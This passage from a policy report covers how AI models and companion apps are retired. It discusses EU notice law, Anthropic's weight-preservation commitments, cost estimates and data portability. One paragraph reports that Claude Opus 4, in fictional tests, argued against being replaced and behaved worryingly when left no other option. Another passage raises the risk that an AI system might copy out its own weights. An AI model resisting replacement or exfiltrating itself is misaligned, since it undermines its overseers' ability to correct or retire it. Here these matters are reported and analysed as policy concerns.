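In the researchers' mock-ups, the companion is a cloud, because people know that clouds don't last, and it eventually suggests parting. Nobody has tested these designs with users. The first two principles would suit an app that is about to close, but the other two would change what companion apps are for. An adult who just wants a companion might resent being treated as a trainee. The researchers accept that some users have few human relationships available to them and that others may prefer an AI one.

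Kim and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the comparison of real disruptions, where a poor explanation made no clear difference to the immediate jump in distress. Part of the reason may be the kind of change that providers explain well. Five of the ten well-explained events on Do and colleagues' full list were withdrawals, and a good explanation doesn't restore a lost companion or model. Their analysis accounted for whether a change took away part of the relationship, but only as a yes or no, so it treated a closure and a new filter alike.

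The two studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured individuals' sense of loss after an ending, while Do and colleagues measured the language of whole forums, where a jump may reflect the shock of first hearing the news. With only 19 events, the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit. Both results make sense if a warning prevents the surprise but not the sense of loss.

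### When EU law requires notice

In the European Union, a company can't give itself an unlimited right to change a consumer service. Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, sets four conditions for changes that go beyond keeping the service up to the required standard:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
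- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company informs the consumer clearly.
- If the change harms her use of the service in more than a minor way, the company tells her reasonably in advance what will change and when, and what her options are. It must do this in a form she can keep, such as an email.

After a harmful change of this kind, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the change or the notice, whichever is later. She does not have this right if the company lets her keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard.

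Article 19 applies only to contracts made from 1 January 2022, when member states had to start applying the directive. A company can't use its terms to take these rights away. Member states can't set stricter or looser rules on the same points, an approach that *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2022) calls maximum harmonisation.

The directive protects people only when they act outside their trade or profession, so it doesn't cover the copywriter's use of a service for work. It can protect people who pay nothing if the company uses their personal data for more than running the service and meeting its legal duties. For example, it could protect users of a free companion app that uses their chats to target advertising.

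### A companion that changes overnight

Suppose the woman whose companion asked about her job interview lives in Dublin and paid €120 on 1 January 2026 for a year of the service. On the night of 30 June, the provider switches to a cheaper model. The next morning, her companion still remembers her, but its teasing tone has become polite and impersonal. The terms say only that the company may change the service at any time. On 5 July, she gets an email about "improvements".

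*Does the directive protect her?* Yes. She is a consumer, she pays for the service, and she made the contract after 2021.

The four conditions do not apply if the company had to make the change to keep the service up to standard, for example to repair a security hole. Saving money is not such a reason.

The contract must give a valid reason, and "at any time" is not one. The directive's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, give examples of valid reasons, such as adapting to new technology or to more users (European Union, 2019). They also allow "other important operational reasons", so a better-drafted contract could probably have met this condition.

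*Does the change cost her anything?* No.

*Is the harm more than minor?* This is the hardest question because the test is objective and depends on what is normal for services of the same type, not on how upset she is. The company could argue that the new model writes as well as any rival's. She could answer that a stable character is the main thing a companion app sells. Someone who had the same experience with a general assistant would have a weaker case.

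*Did the company give proper notice?* No. The email came five days after the change and did not mention that she could leave.

If the harm is more than minor, she has until 4 August to end the contract. If she ends it on 31 July, the company must refund €50 within 14 days for the remaining five months. It would owe her another €10 for July if the changed service also fell below the required standard, which depends partly on what the company had advertised. In that case, she could ask the company to fix the service instead of ending the contract. This might mean restoring the old companion, unless that was impossible or disproportionately expensive.

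A refund of €50 or €60 is small next to what she would lose by leaving, and the right to leave helps the most attached users least. The exception for companies that keep the old version available may help her more, since it gives the company a reason to keep it. Replika restored the old version for existing users in 2023, but only after weeks of protest. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, it probably met the terms of this exception for subscribers but not for free users, who would have had to start paying.

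### Other rules on notice

Article 19 covers changes to a service, but the EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 is more relevant when a company ends a contract altogether. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds for doing so, and those that let it alter a service without a valid reason. Unfair terms don't bind consumers, but a court has to judge each case, and the directive doesn't specify how many days' notice is reasonable.

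Under a 2019 EU regulation, online platforms had to give business users at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and 30 days' notice with reasons before cutting one off altogether. The rules covered platforms where businesses reach consumers, such as app stores, so they would not normally help a developer who only calls a model through an API. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

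A year later, in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), the Commission announced its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations. The concerns behind it include manipulative design, influencer marketing and addictive design, which are more about how companies attract users than about how the relationship ends. The European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions in mid-November 2026, so users can't rely on it.

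California has passed safety rules for chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want such rules to also cover how companies discontinue AI companions.

### When notice fails or does harm

OpenAI should not have had to wait a month before withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Article 19 has no separate exception for emergencies, though a company could argue that it was only restoring the service to the required standard, or that an hour's warning was reasonable in the circumstances. A clearer rule would let a company act immediately and explain within a few days. The explanation need not describe how a new safety filter works, because some users who believe a filter has trapped their companion will look for a way around it.

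A company that can't pay its hosting bill can't promise another 30 days of service. In October 2026 Character.AI could tell users only that it might close. A right to a refund is also worth less in bankruptcy, because the subscriber has to wait with the other creditors. Lawmakers could require an earlier warning, perhaps when a company starts running out of money, but the warning might scare off the subscribers and investors who could have saved it.

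An email satisfies Article 19, but many people never open emails from an app. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest a "sunset mode" in which the companion itself mentions the coming change. This would reach almost everyone who still uses the app, but it would need strict limits, since a companion that begged to be saved could be very effective at selling subscriptions. If every small adjustment to a model produced an email, people would soon ignore the important ones, so it makes sense to reserve advance warnings for changes that make the service worse.

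A warning may also cause users to start grieving before the service ends. *The Deprecation Grief Protocol* (2026), a self-published paper based on public testimonies, lists "anticipatory loss" among users' reactions to the end of a model, though testimonies can't show how common it is. Kim and colleagues compared a warning with no warning, so their experiment doesn't show whether a month's notice is easier on users than a week's. A provider could announce the date early and let each user decide how often to see reminders. Anyone who found the wait painful could end the relationship sooner.

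### Objecting to the end of a whole model

When a provider bars one person, an appeal can be simple. An adult whom an age check has mistaken for a child can send proof, and someone can correct the mistake. Retiring a model is different because the provider has not judged anyone individually, and it would make little sense to keep a large model running for one person who won an appeal.

A duty to give reasons would still make a difference. It would have required OpenAI to explain, when it removed GPT-4o for good, which users its 0.1% figure referred to and why it had rejected alternatives such as a later date or a higher price. Some reasons are commercially sensitive or could help an attacker, and a company could give those to a regulator in confidence. But if nobody checks the reasons, companies will tend to offer stock phrases about serving users better.

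Individuals could also ask for more time. The charity with the hospital letters needed only about ten more days, and a disabled person who communicates through a particular model might need several months. Organisations got extra weeks with GPT-4o, so a service can end later for some users than for others, but an individual with an equally good reason had no way to claim that extra time.

To challenge the decision itself, users would probably have to act together. For example, a law could let 5,000 users, or a consumer organisation acting for them, ask an outside reviewer to examine a planned retirement. The reviewer might have 14 days to check the company's reasons and the help it is giving users, and could postpone the retirement by up to 60 days. The company could still retire the model after that, and the retirement of a dangerous model could not be postponed.

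Such a review would cost money, because the company would have to keep paying for computers it wanted to use for something else. It could also be hard on users, because if people struggle to move on when they think a loss is reversible, a pending appeal could keep them hoping for months. This is a good reason for short deadlines and a final answer.

The nearest thing to a way to object in the Digital Content Directive is its rule on enforcement. Each member state must allow at least one kind of body, such as a public authority or a consumer organisation, to take action when companies break the national rules. This matters because few people would go to court over €60. But such a body can argue only that a company broke the rules, not that retiring the model was a bad decision.

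A company can also consult users before it decides. Some #Keep4o protesters objected that they had been given no say. They might have been less angry if OpenAI had consulted them, even if it had then made the same decision.

Users' approval is a poor test of whether a model is safe, but users know much more than the company about what they use it for and how long they would need to replace it. Consulting them is therefore most useful before the company sets a date for withdrawing the model.

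## Keeping old models and services available

Notice gives people time to prepare for the loss of a model, but many would rather keep it. The table lists the ways to let them do so, roughly from weakest to strongest. In escrow, a company deposits its software with a third party, who gives it to customers if a specified event occurs, such as the company closing.

| Form of continuity | What the user keeps | Who pays | How it fails |
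|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage, without access | A chance that the model will return | The provider, though storage is cheap | The provider never restores the model, or closes |
| Temporary access to the old version | The model for some weeks or months | Usually the provider | The end date comes before the user is ready |
| Paid or limited long-term access | The model, with no fixed end date | Users, through a subscription or a higher price | The provider raises the price or ends the offer |
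| Escrow | A copy that someone else might run | The provider or its customers | The copy is incomplete, or nobody can afford to run it |
| Release of weights or server software | A copy that the provider can't take back | Whoever runs it | Users lack the computers or skills, and nobody repairs faults |
| Funded wind-down or successor operator | The whole service, at least for a while | A reserve, an insurer or a buyer | The money runs out, or the new owner changes the service |

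A provider that preserves only a companion's weights, without its prompt, character description and memory, has kept only part of what the user knew.

### Anthropic stores its old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic called this a small, low-cost first step that would let it bring old models back later, but it didn't promise to do so.

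One of Anthropic's reasons is that some users find a particular model especially useful or appealing, and another is that researchers need old models to compare with new ones. A third is how models behave when faced with replacement. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 usually used ethical means to argue against being replaced, but when the scenario left it no other option, it behaved in ways that worried Anthropic. Anthropic hopes that less drastic retirements will make such behaviour less likely. Its fourth, more tentative reason is that retirement might matter morally for the models' own sake.

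When Anthropic deprecates a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and records any preferences the model expresses, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who had come to value a model facing retirement, and Anthropic published a support page for people switching models.

Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, everyone with a paid claude.ai account could still use the model, and developers could apply for API access, which the company said it would grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of its character. It also gave the model a newsletter, where staff would post the model's essays weekly for at least three months.

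A subscriber who was attached to Opus 3 therefore lost very little. But Anthropic set no minimum period for this access and can still change the subscription price or end the offer. It also said it was not committing to do the same for other models. It has since retired seven more from its API, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. In its list of deprecations, Anthropic mentions no continued access to any of the seven, only a hope of making past models public again "at some point".

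The promise to store weights is firmer because it covers every public model and costs little to keep. But it is a public statement that the company could revise. It also ends if the company fails, which is when users might need it most, because creditors may want to sell the models.

### xAI releases an old model

Other companies have mostly offered temporary access. OpenAI gave subscribers about six more months with GPT-4o, and AWS lets some model makers charge extra for an old model before its end date. But in August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, a model it had used the year before, so it can't take the model away from anyone who has downloaded it.

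But few people could run it at home. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reports that the files take up about 500 GB and that the model needs eight GPUs (the specialised chips that run most AI models), each with at least 40 GB of memory. Most users would have to rely on a company to run it for them. If that company raised its prices, they could move to another, because any host that accepts xAI's licence can download the same weights.

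The release is also incomplete. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the finished model's weights but no training code or information about the training data. The missing material matters more to researchers than to someone who just wants the same replies. xAI said it would release Grok 3 within six months, according to Jiang in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, but users can't run the model themselves until it is released.

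Escrow could prevent a company from abandoning a plan to keep an old service available, because a third party would already have the files. The deposit would have to include the model's weights and the software that handles prompts and memory, and the company would have to update the deposit whenever it changed the service. A company that rents the model for its companion app has no weights to deposit, so users might recover the character's description and the app's code but find that the model is no longer available.

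Another problem is that releasing a companion's code doesn't keep it running unless someone pays for the other work needed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a story by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. The owners of some digital pets persuade the developers to release the code after the pets' virtual world closes. Only about twenty owners are left by then, and they can't afford to adapt the code to a new platform. A company offers to pay if it can turn copies of the pets into sexual partners for its customers.

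### What one more model costs

Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow "roughly linearly" with the number of models it serves. Ten old models therefore cost about ten times as much as one, even if the total number of users is the same. Each model needs computers ready to run it, even when hardly anyone is using it. Engineers also have to keep it working as they replace chips, fix security holes and rewrite the software around it.

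Suppose a provider keeps one old model on two servers with eight GPUs each. All the figures are invented. At $2.50 per GPU per hour, the servers cost $28,800 for a 30-day month, and engineers' time brings the fixed cost to $50,000. The provider also spends $1 a month on extra computing for each user. With *N* users, the monthly cost per user is $50,000 / *N* + $1.

| Users of the old model | Share of the fixed cost | Total monthly cost per user |
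|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.05 | $1.05 |

If 100,000 people use ten old models equally, each model has only 10,000 users and the cost per person rises from $1.50 to $6. A provider could serve users more cheaply by keeping only the one or two models that users care about most.

If the provider charged an extra $20 a month for the old model, it would need about 2,630 subscribers to break even. Subscriber numbers will probably fall as people try newer models. Once they drop below that level, the provider has to raise the price, which drives more subscribers away. The provider could delay this by running the model on one server or only in the evenings, and a user who wants a weekly conversation with an old companion might not mind.

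On these assumptions, the fixed cost is a good reason to retire a model with 1,000 users but a poor one to retire a model with a million. But servers can also be scarce. If a provider could use the same ones to sell a new model to more people, keeping the old model also costs it that income. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs the capacity. It hasn't published the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would cost to treat every model like Opus 3.

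### Saving for the end of a service

A provider that expects to close could use savings to keep the service running for a few months. In the example, six months of service for 100,000 users would cost $900,000, or $9 each. The provider could save that by setting aside 25 cents from each user's monthly payment for three years. But a company that failed after six months would have saved only $1.50 per user, and the companies that fail are often young.

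Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to maintain the computers and software that companions need. Insurance could cover an early failure because many companies would pay into the same fund. However, insurers would probably charge new companies the most. Many app companies could also make claims at once if one large upstream supplier failed. Whoever holds the money would have to keep it legally separate from the provider's own, or the provider's creditors could claim it in a bankruptcy.

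A successor can keep a service open much longer than a reserve can. But as the Character.AI sale showed, a buyer doesn't have to promise to keep any particular model, and users may end up depending on a company they didn't choose.

### When a telephone company ends a service

US telephone companies already have to do more than give notice before they discontinue a service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) order *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) explains that a carrier needs the FCC's permission to discontinue, reduce or impair a telecommunications service. The carrier must also notify its customers, who can object. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2026), the FCC considers the carrier's cost of continuing the service, how much people need it, and whether they can get an adequate alternative at a reasonable price.

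The FCC rarely stops a carrier from discontinuing a service. It normally grants an application automatically on the 31st day after publishing it, though the wait has been 60 days for carriers that dominate their market. In five years, it removed only 11 applications from the automatic process, nine of them because of a government shutdown, and it granted all 11.

Some of the rules would be useful for AI even if requests to end a service were nearly always approved. A carrier can stop selling an old service to new customers and let existing customers keep it, if it tells them the earliest date on which it will ask to end the service. A reseller whose wholesaler is replacing an old telephone service must tell its own customers as soon as practicable. A similar rule for AI would help people who use a product built on someone else's model, such as the app that simplifies hospital letters. The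 FCC's *Discontinuance of Telecommunications and/or Interconnected VoIP Service* says that even a bankrupt company must notify its customers in writing.

The FCC's experience also supports providers' worry that they will have to keep old technology for too long. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, reports that one company was spending about $6 billion a year to maintain copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. In 2016 the FCC adopted a demanding test of whether a replacement service was good enough, and it received no applications under that test for nearly eight years. Its 2026 order replaces the test with a list of acceptable services and gives dominant carriers the 31-day timetable. The order took effect on 20 May, but the FCC postponed several central rules indefinitely, including those on the timetable and notices.

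Telephone services are much easier to replace than AI companions. Someone who moves from a copper line to a mobile phone can still call the same friends and the emergency services. An official can check whether the new phone service works at that address, but not whether a new model is an adequate replacement for a particular person's companion. Replacing the copywriter's model is more like replacing a phone line, because the copywriter could show with examples whether another model does the same job.

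### Games that stop working

In April 2024 the publisher Ubisoft shut down The Crew, and people who had bought the game could no longer play it. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) reports that more than 1.29 million people signed a petition asking the EU to require publishers to leave games playable after ending support. GPT-4o's admirers similarly asked OpenAI to let others run the model, which it no longer offered.

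The petition did not produce a law. The European Commission said on 16 June that it could not propose such a duty at this stage, partly because of publishers' intellectual property rights (*Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative*, 2026). It planned to begin talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code for ending games. It also noted that players may be owed a refund if a game ends earlier than the contract says or than they could reasonably expect. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks regulators and courts may come to use a voluntary code as a benchmark. Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) reports that the campaign has meanwhile turned to amending that act.

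California came closer to passing a law with its Protect Our Games Act, which would require publishers to give 60 days' notice and then a way to keep playing, such as an offline version or player-run servers, unless security or legal reasons made this impossible. The State Assembly passed the bill by 43 votes to 16, according to PC Gamer's *The Stop Killing Games movement hits another major milestone*. Rodriguez-Amat writes that a Senate committee then passed it on 29 June 2026, but LegiScan's legislative record, *CA AB1921*, shows that the bill failed in that committee, which was allowed to reconsider it.

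In October 2026, US Representative Ritchie Torres announced a national bill that would also cover online games whose servers have closed, reports Wilde (2026) in *US lawmaker calls videogame purchases rentals disguised as sales*. The bill would require the Federal Trade Commission to write rules under which buying a game means owning it, according to TechSpot's *New proposed bill would make video games something you own, not rent* (2026).

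A game is easier to keep running than most AI services. The player's own computer usually runs most of the game, so a publisher may be able to remove the need for a server or let players run one. A large language model needs powerful chips for every reply. Many players also paid once for a game they expected to keep, while AI subscribers pay for a month at a time and have a weaker claim to anything after that. OpenMoxie, the free software for the Moxie robot, shows that letting users run the server can still work for some AI products.

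### Why a duty could be dangerous

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic releases a model and finds out several months later that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. The company would have to shut the model down immediately. Haggstrom argues that even storing the weights could then be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have promised to keep the weights.

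A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested storing such a model offline in a secure facility, where safety researchers could study it until it was deleted on a fixed date. This would reduce the risk, but deleting the model would still break Anthropic's promise. Anthropic could avoid this by adding an exception for dangerous models before it needs one.

Releasing the weights creates a bigger problem, because nobody can recall them. If a released companion model turns out to encourage self-harm, its developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and people can remove safeguards from their own copies. Age doesn't make a model any safer for a person who is attached to it, though it makes the model less worrying in some other ways, since newer models are usually better at dangerous technical tasks.

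Users who are attached to a model may also oppose a withdrawal that would protect them. Some people campaigned to keep GPT-4o while families were suing OpenAI over harm they said the model had done. Haggstrom regards the attachment to GPT-4o as misguided because the model's flattery could reinforce people's prejudices and misconceptions. Such campaigners could use a legal right to continuity to delay a withdrawal even when the company was right to make it.

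Knox and colleagues raise a related concern about relationships that have no natural end. They quote a Replika user who had begun to worry about what would happen to the companion if the conversations stopped. A duty to keep companions available might prolong relationships that people would be better off leaving. The researchers present this harm as a hypothesis for others to test, and nobody has to use a companion just because it is available. But people who feel guilty about leaving may find it harder to leave if the companion is always there.

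A duty could also protect large companies from competition. In the hosting example, a start-up with 1,000 customers who pay $10 a month takes in $10,000, and keeping one old model would cost it $51,000. It might decide not to improve its model, or not to launch at all. EGDF, a federation of European game developers, makes a similar point about games when it asks for a code that suits small firms.

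### A narrower duty

Because of the safety objection, the duty to keep a model available can't be absolute. It could have the same emergency exception as a rule on notice, which lets the provider act first and explain afterwards. Some providers would be tempted to call a commercial decision a safety measure, so a regulator would need the power to order refunds or to make the provider restore a model that turned out to be harmless. This exception works only while the provider controls the model, which is a good reason not to require providers to release weights.

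Scaling the duty to how much people rely on a service would remove part of the cost. The law could require more of a provider that sells a lasting relationship or a communication aid than of one that sells recipes. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because Soulmate's users and Moxie's owners lost their companions when small services closed. A start-up might instead have to put its software in escrow or set aside a few cents from each payment.

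Any fixed threshold would encourage providers to retire models just before reaching it. If a year on sale entitled existing users to a long period of extra access, some companies would retire models after eleven months. A gradual scale would avoid this. For example, each six months on sale could add one month of access for existing users, so a model sold for two years would stay open to them for four more months. A provider that changed its model every few weeks would have to offer very little extra access, but its users would also have had less time to get used to any one version.

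When the model itself is the danger, a provider can help its users without keeping the model available. It could offer them refunds, a record of their conversations and someone to talk to. The comparison of real disruptions suggested that such help may reduce loneliness.

Knox and colleagues also suggest giving the character a happier ending. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left their owners instead of dying. Such a story might comfort a child but insult an adult who had lost a companion of three years, so the provider should at least let people choose. A farewell would be no use to the copywriter, who needs another model that can do the work and enough time with both models to make sure that it can.

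## Taking data and a companion to another provider

A user who can't keep a model may still be able to take some of what she has built to another service. She then loses less by leaving, and her old provider doesn't have to run anything for longer. How much this helps depends on which parts of the companion she can take.

| Part of the companion | Can the user take it? | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
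| Chat logs | Usually, as an exported file | The new app may use only a small part of them at a time |
| Memories the app shows her | Yes, by hand if necessary | They become notes for the new model |
| Instructions and descriptions she wrote | Yes | Another model follows them in its own way |
| A character description someone else wrote | Sometimes | She has to guess whatever is missing |
| The provider's hidden instructions | No | The new provider adds its own |
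| The way the app picks memories to use | No | The new app may bring up different things |
| The model's weights | Only if the developer releases them | She, or a company she pays, can run the same model |

Hobbyists often store a character's name, description and sample dialogue in a character card, a file that several chat apps can read. Chatbot Manager's *All Download Options* describes a tool that saves Character.AI characters as these cards, but warns that the definition and example messages may be hidden. The tool can't download Janitor AI characters with hidden settings at all. Creators may have good reasons to hide their work from copyists, but hiding it means someone can talk to a character for a year without seeing the text that shaped it.

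### Moving one companion

Suppose the woman whose companion remembered the man with the loud tie decides to move to another service. She and the companion have exchanged 350,000 words in a year, the same rate as Li Linlin and her AI boyfriend in China. Apart from that rate, the example is invented.

She first exports her chats. The file is easier for programs to read than for people, so she converts it to plain text. The text is about 470,000 tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token. Some models can take in that much at once, but processing it again for every message would be slow and expensive, so she asks a model to condense the year into 3,500 words, one for every hundred in the original. The summary mentions her job interview and her nerves about the panel but leaves out the tie.

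She then describes the companion's manner ("warm, teasing, short replies") and adds twenty old exchanges for the new model to imitate. Examples usually convey a style better than adjectives. She pastes everything into the new app, whose provider puts its own hidden instructions before her text.

In the first conversation, she writes that she got the job. The new companion congratulates her, mentions that she had been nervous and asks how she feels. It has the facts right, but the old one would have asked whether the loud tie was now her boss. She adds the tie to the notes. Now the companion mentions it every evening because the notes are always in the model's context, whereas the old app mentioned it only when it was relevant.

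She can keep correcting the notes, and the new companion may become more like the old one. But some of what she misses came from the old model's weights and from how the old app selected memories, neither of which was in the file.

### Whether a persona survives a new model

Many people have tried to rebuild a companion. In Jaime Banks's study of the Soulmate closure, as summarised by Lai, people who saw their companion as something portable, such as an idea or a set of data, tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as dead. The characters that Doubao's users rebuilt in Maoxiang differed from the originals.

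The replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 comes closer to a test of portability. ChatGPT's users stayed in the same app and kept their old conversations, so they didn't have to export or convert anything. The main change was the model, yet some users no longer recognised their companion. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", Lai reports. Others in Lai's sample complained that it was less creative or ignored their feelings. A companion can seem lost even when its history stays in place, and a perfect export wouldn't have prevented that.

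This is still weak evidence about how often a persona survives. People who were angry about the lack of warning may have judged the new model harshly, and both protests and studies of loss tend to miss people who were content with the replacement.

A researcher could learn more from a blind test. She could show a user 20 pairs of replies to the same messages, one from the original companion and one from the copy, and ask him to pick the original in each pair. A user who couldn't tell them apart would get about 10 right, and would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The researcher could separately test what the copy knows about its shared history with the user, since a copy may know the facts and still sound wrong. The blind test has to happen while the original is still running, which is another reason for a provider to keep the old model available for a time after releasing the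 new one.

### Export and import tools

General assistants let users download their chats, but companies differ in how long the file takes to arrive and how long users have to collect it. The table includes Character.AI for comparison.

| Service | Wait for the file | Time to download it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Up to 7 days | 24 hours |
| Claude | "A small delay" | 24 hours |
| Meta AI | Up to 30 days | 4 days |
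| Character.AI | 3 to 4 weeks | 7 days |

The figures for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. OpenAI's guide for universities, *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, says the file can include conversations, attached files and account information. Saved memories aren't on that list, so it would be safer to copy them by hand. OpenAI also warns that the process is not a full migration. If a student uploads the file to a personal account, ChatGPT can refer to it, but the old chats don't reappear as separate conversations.

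Claude's users can export their chat history and account information from the web or desktop app but not from a phone, and the file leaves out documents they uploaded, according to Anthropic. Anthropic says on its privacy site that users can't import this file into another personal Claude account. Moving between Claude accounts therefore takes much the same work as moving to a rival. Google offers downloads of Gemini activity through Takeout, its general export service.

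Meta goes further in letting users send their Meta AI data directly to an external service and choose how often to repeat the transfer. Regular transfers are valuable because a copy already exists elsewhere if the service closes without warning.

Importing usually means giving the new assistant text to read. A user can ask the old assistant to list everything it remembers about her, then paste the answer into the new one. Anthropic and Google have both built import tools that work this way. The process takes minutes, but the old model writes the list and may omit things or make them up, so it is worth reading the list before pasting it.

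### Exporting from Character.AI during the bankruptcy

When Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in *An Update on Character.ai*, it reminded users that they could export their data but didn't mention how long this would take. *Character.AI破產求售，40位檢察長要求保護聊天資料* (林, 2026) reports that, as of 15 October, the company's help page said an export could take three to four weeks and the download link would work for seven days after the company emailed it. The page was marked as updated on 8 October, four days before the bankruptcy filing.

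EshAlora notes that unofficial guides give a wait of hours to days, so the official figure may overstate the usual wait. But a user could plan only around the official figure, which fitted badly with the timing of the sale.

| Date of request in 2026 | File due, by the official estimate | What happens by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October, the bankruptcy filing | 2–9 November | No buyer for the app yet |
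| 14 November, first named bidder for the app | 5–12 December | The auction is over, and perhaps the hearing too |
| 2 December, winner announced | 23–30 December | The sale is about to complete |

On 25 November, the news article *Character.AI Chat Auction* (Reyes, 2026) warned that a new data request would probably miss the auction on 1 December. A week later, *Character.AI's Bankruptcy Sale Covers 21 Million Accounts' Chats* (Pritchard, 2026), also a news article, told readers that a file requested then would arrive after the court hearing.

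Missing those dates mattered mainly to people who wanted a copy of their data and also wanted to keep their chats out of the sale. Someone who only wanted a copy could collect it later, because the service kept running. Deleting an account is permanent, so 林 advises users to wait for the file and check it before deleting. Someone who asked for a copy on 25 November and followed that advice could not have deleted her account until mid-December. Even then, deletion might not have kept her chats out of the sale. KBY Technologies' *Character.AI Auction of Private Chats* (2026) notes that neither the company nor the attorneys general had explained whether deleted accounts would be excluded.

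The delay would have been much worse if no buyer had appeared. If a service closes on a week's notice, as Soulmate did, but takes four weeks to produce an export file, nobody receives one in time. A sensible rule would require a provider to deliver every export before shutting down and to keep the files available for some weeks afterwards.

### The right to portability in the GDPR

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. They can pass it to another company, or have the first company send it directly if that is technically feasible. The right covers data processed automatically on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with them. The company normally has a month to respond and can take two more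 for complex requests, so Character.AI's official estimate would be within the limit.

The messages the woman in Dublin typed are plainly data she provided, but her companion's memories are harder to classify. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines that treat data a company observes, such as a record of someone's activity, as provided by that person. The guidelines exclude what the company infers from that data. A note that her sister lives in Cork repeats something she wrote, so she has a good argument for including it in a request for her data, but a note that she "seeks reassurance before big decisions" is an inference, which Article 20 probably doesn't cover.

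She can still request that note under Article 15, which gives people access to the personal data a company holds about them, including inferences. But Article 15 doesn't require the company to provide it in a format that another app can import. A companion's familiarity with her may depend on exactly these inferences, so the law draws the line in an awkward place. One argument for keeping it there is that a company's method of drawing useful conclusions may be its own work, but that is a better reason to protect the method than to withhold the conclusions about her.

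Her description of the companion may not be personal data, but a consumer who ends a contract under the Digital Content Directive can also recover non-personal content she created, with some exceptions, free of charge and in a common format. None of these rules requires a new provider to accept the file or make a companion from it.

### The Data Act and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers switching between "data processing services", which broadly means cloud computing. A provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge no more than its own costs for the switch,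 and from then on it may not charge for switching at all.

The rules suit the charity with the hospital letters if it rents a model through a cloud platform. The charity could take its inputs, outputs and other exportable data, but not the provider's trade secrets, which would normally include the weights. The timetable starts when the customer decides to leave, so it doesn't give the charity more time when a supplier retires the model.

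It is less clear whether a companion app counts. The Act protects individuals as well as businesses, and it can cover software that runs in the cloud. But its definition concerns access to a shared pool of configurable computing resources, while a companion app's user gets a conversation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for contracts made by 12 September 2025 if the service is heavily customised or the provider is small.

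The Digital Markets Act (DMA) would do more for users of the largest assistants. It requires companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers to provide free and effective data portability, including continuous access. This covers both the data users supply and the data their activity generates. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reports that more than 40 companies have used the resulting tools, for example to build services on people's social media or shopping data, though users often don't know the tools exist.

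None of the 23 services that the European Commission listed in April 2026 as designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) was a stand-alone AI assistant. The Commission's *DMA Review* says the Act already covers AI features that form part of a designated service. The Commission also plans to consider whether some assistants are "virtual assistants", a category in the Act. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, says that category could include ChatGPT and Claude. By June, large companies were telling the Commission how many people used their assistants, Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation*.

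The Commission did designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits for ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but it doesn't give anyone a better way to move a companion.

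Even a broad reading of the DMA would probably not cover most companion apps. The usual threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Character.AI had roughly 12 million worldwide. Small companies need some relief from expensive rules, but a plain file of chats and character descriptions costs little to produce, and users of small apps often need it most.

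### What easier transfers could cost

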